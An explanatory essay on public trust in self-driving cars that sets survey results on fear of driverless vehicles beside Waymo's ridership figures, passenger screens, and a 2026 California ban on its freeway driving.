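AAA, the American motoring association, has surveyed drivers about their fear of self-driving vehicles for a decade. The share who were afraid fell from 75% in Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) to about 60% by early 2025, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). The CollisionWeek article also reports that 13% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year before. In an AAA survey covered by FI Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 74% of respondents knew about driverless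 taxis and 53% said they would not hail one.

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that, among drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation, comfort with driverless taxis declined between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. Few passengers can explain how either works, but trains run on fixed tracks, which may make them seem more predictable.

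Some objections to self-driving cars have nothing to do with how the cars work, so explaining why a car braked would not address them. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported that Britons were the most wary of the eight populations, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Their greatest fear was job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

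### Who rides in driverless taxis

Despite these fears, Waymo, Alphabet's American driverless-taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, based on state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

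The survey results and ridership figures can both be accurate. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13% who would trust a self-driving vehicle amount to about 31 million people. Waymo could fill its cars many times over with those people alone. Ride counts also do not show how many people ride, because 500,000 rides could come from 100,000 people taking five each.

*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents. In the past year, 5% had used a driverless taxi and 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Only 9% rated driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

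A woman who feels safer without a strange driver might therefore take a Waymo while still worrying about its driving. Other passengers want privacy. In J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, 77% of people who had ridden in a driverless taxi said they would choose one over a car with a driver when they needed a private conversation, if the price were the same.

People who have ridden in a fully automated vehicle are far more confident about doing so than those who have not. J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of riders were confident, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with driverless taxis and 20% of non-riders overall. The company concluded that experience is a main source of trust.

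Riding may well increase confidence, but the same figures could arise if it had no effect. Suppose that 42 of every 100 residents of a city are confident before the service opens, and that 20 of the 100 then try it, including 15 of the confident ones. A survey would find that 75% of riders were confident, compared with 34% of non-riders (27 of 80), even though no one had changed their mind. To measure the effect of riding, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and survey everyone before and after.

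### What the car shows its passengers

Waymo's cars have passenger screens that show a simplified live picture of the road, including the vehicles and pedestrians the car has detected and the path it plans to take. Passengers can compare this picture with the view through the window, but it is only a partial explanation because it shows little about why the car chose that path. If the screen leaves out a cyclist, a passenger has a reason to worry but cannot take the wheel, and can at most ask the car to pull over.

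The screen may reassure people, as explanations did in one of the driving-simulator experiments. Ridership cannot show whether it does, because passengers get the screen along with the rest of the service. They may also have heard about Waymo's safety record. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Price, waiting time, privacy, curiosity and the number of cars on the road also affect ridership, so it could double after Waymo doubles its fleet without the public becoming more trusting.

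Opinion and use can even move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them would consider using it. Waymo could test what the screen contributes by simplifying it in randomly chosen cars and comparing how often those passengers ride again with how often passengers in other cars do. The test would measure only acceptance, because a passenger who rides again may have learned nothing about when the car is likely to make a mistake.

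Regulators can also limit use, whatever passengers think. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. A passenger on an uneventful trip could not have learned about these faults from the screen.
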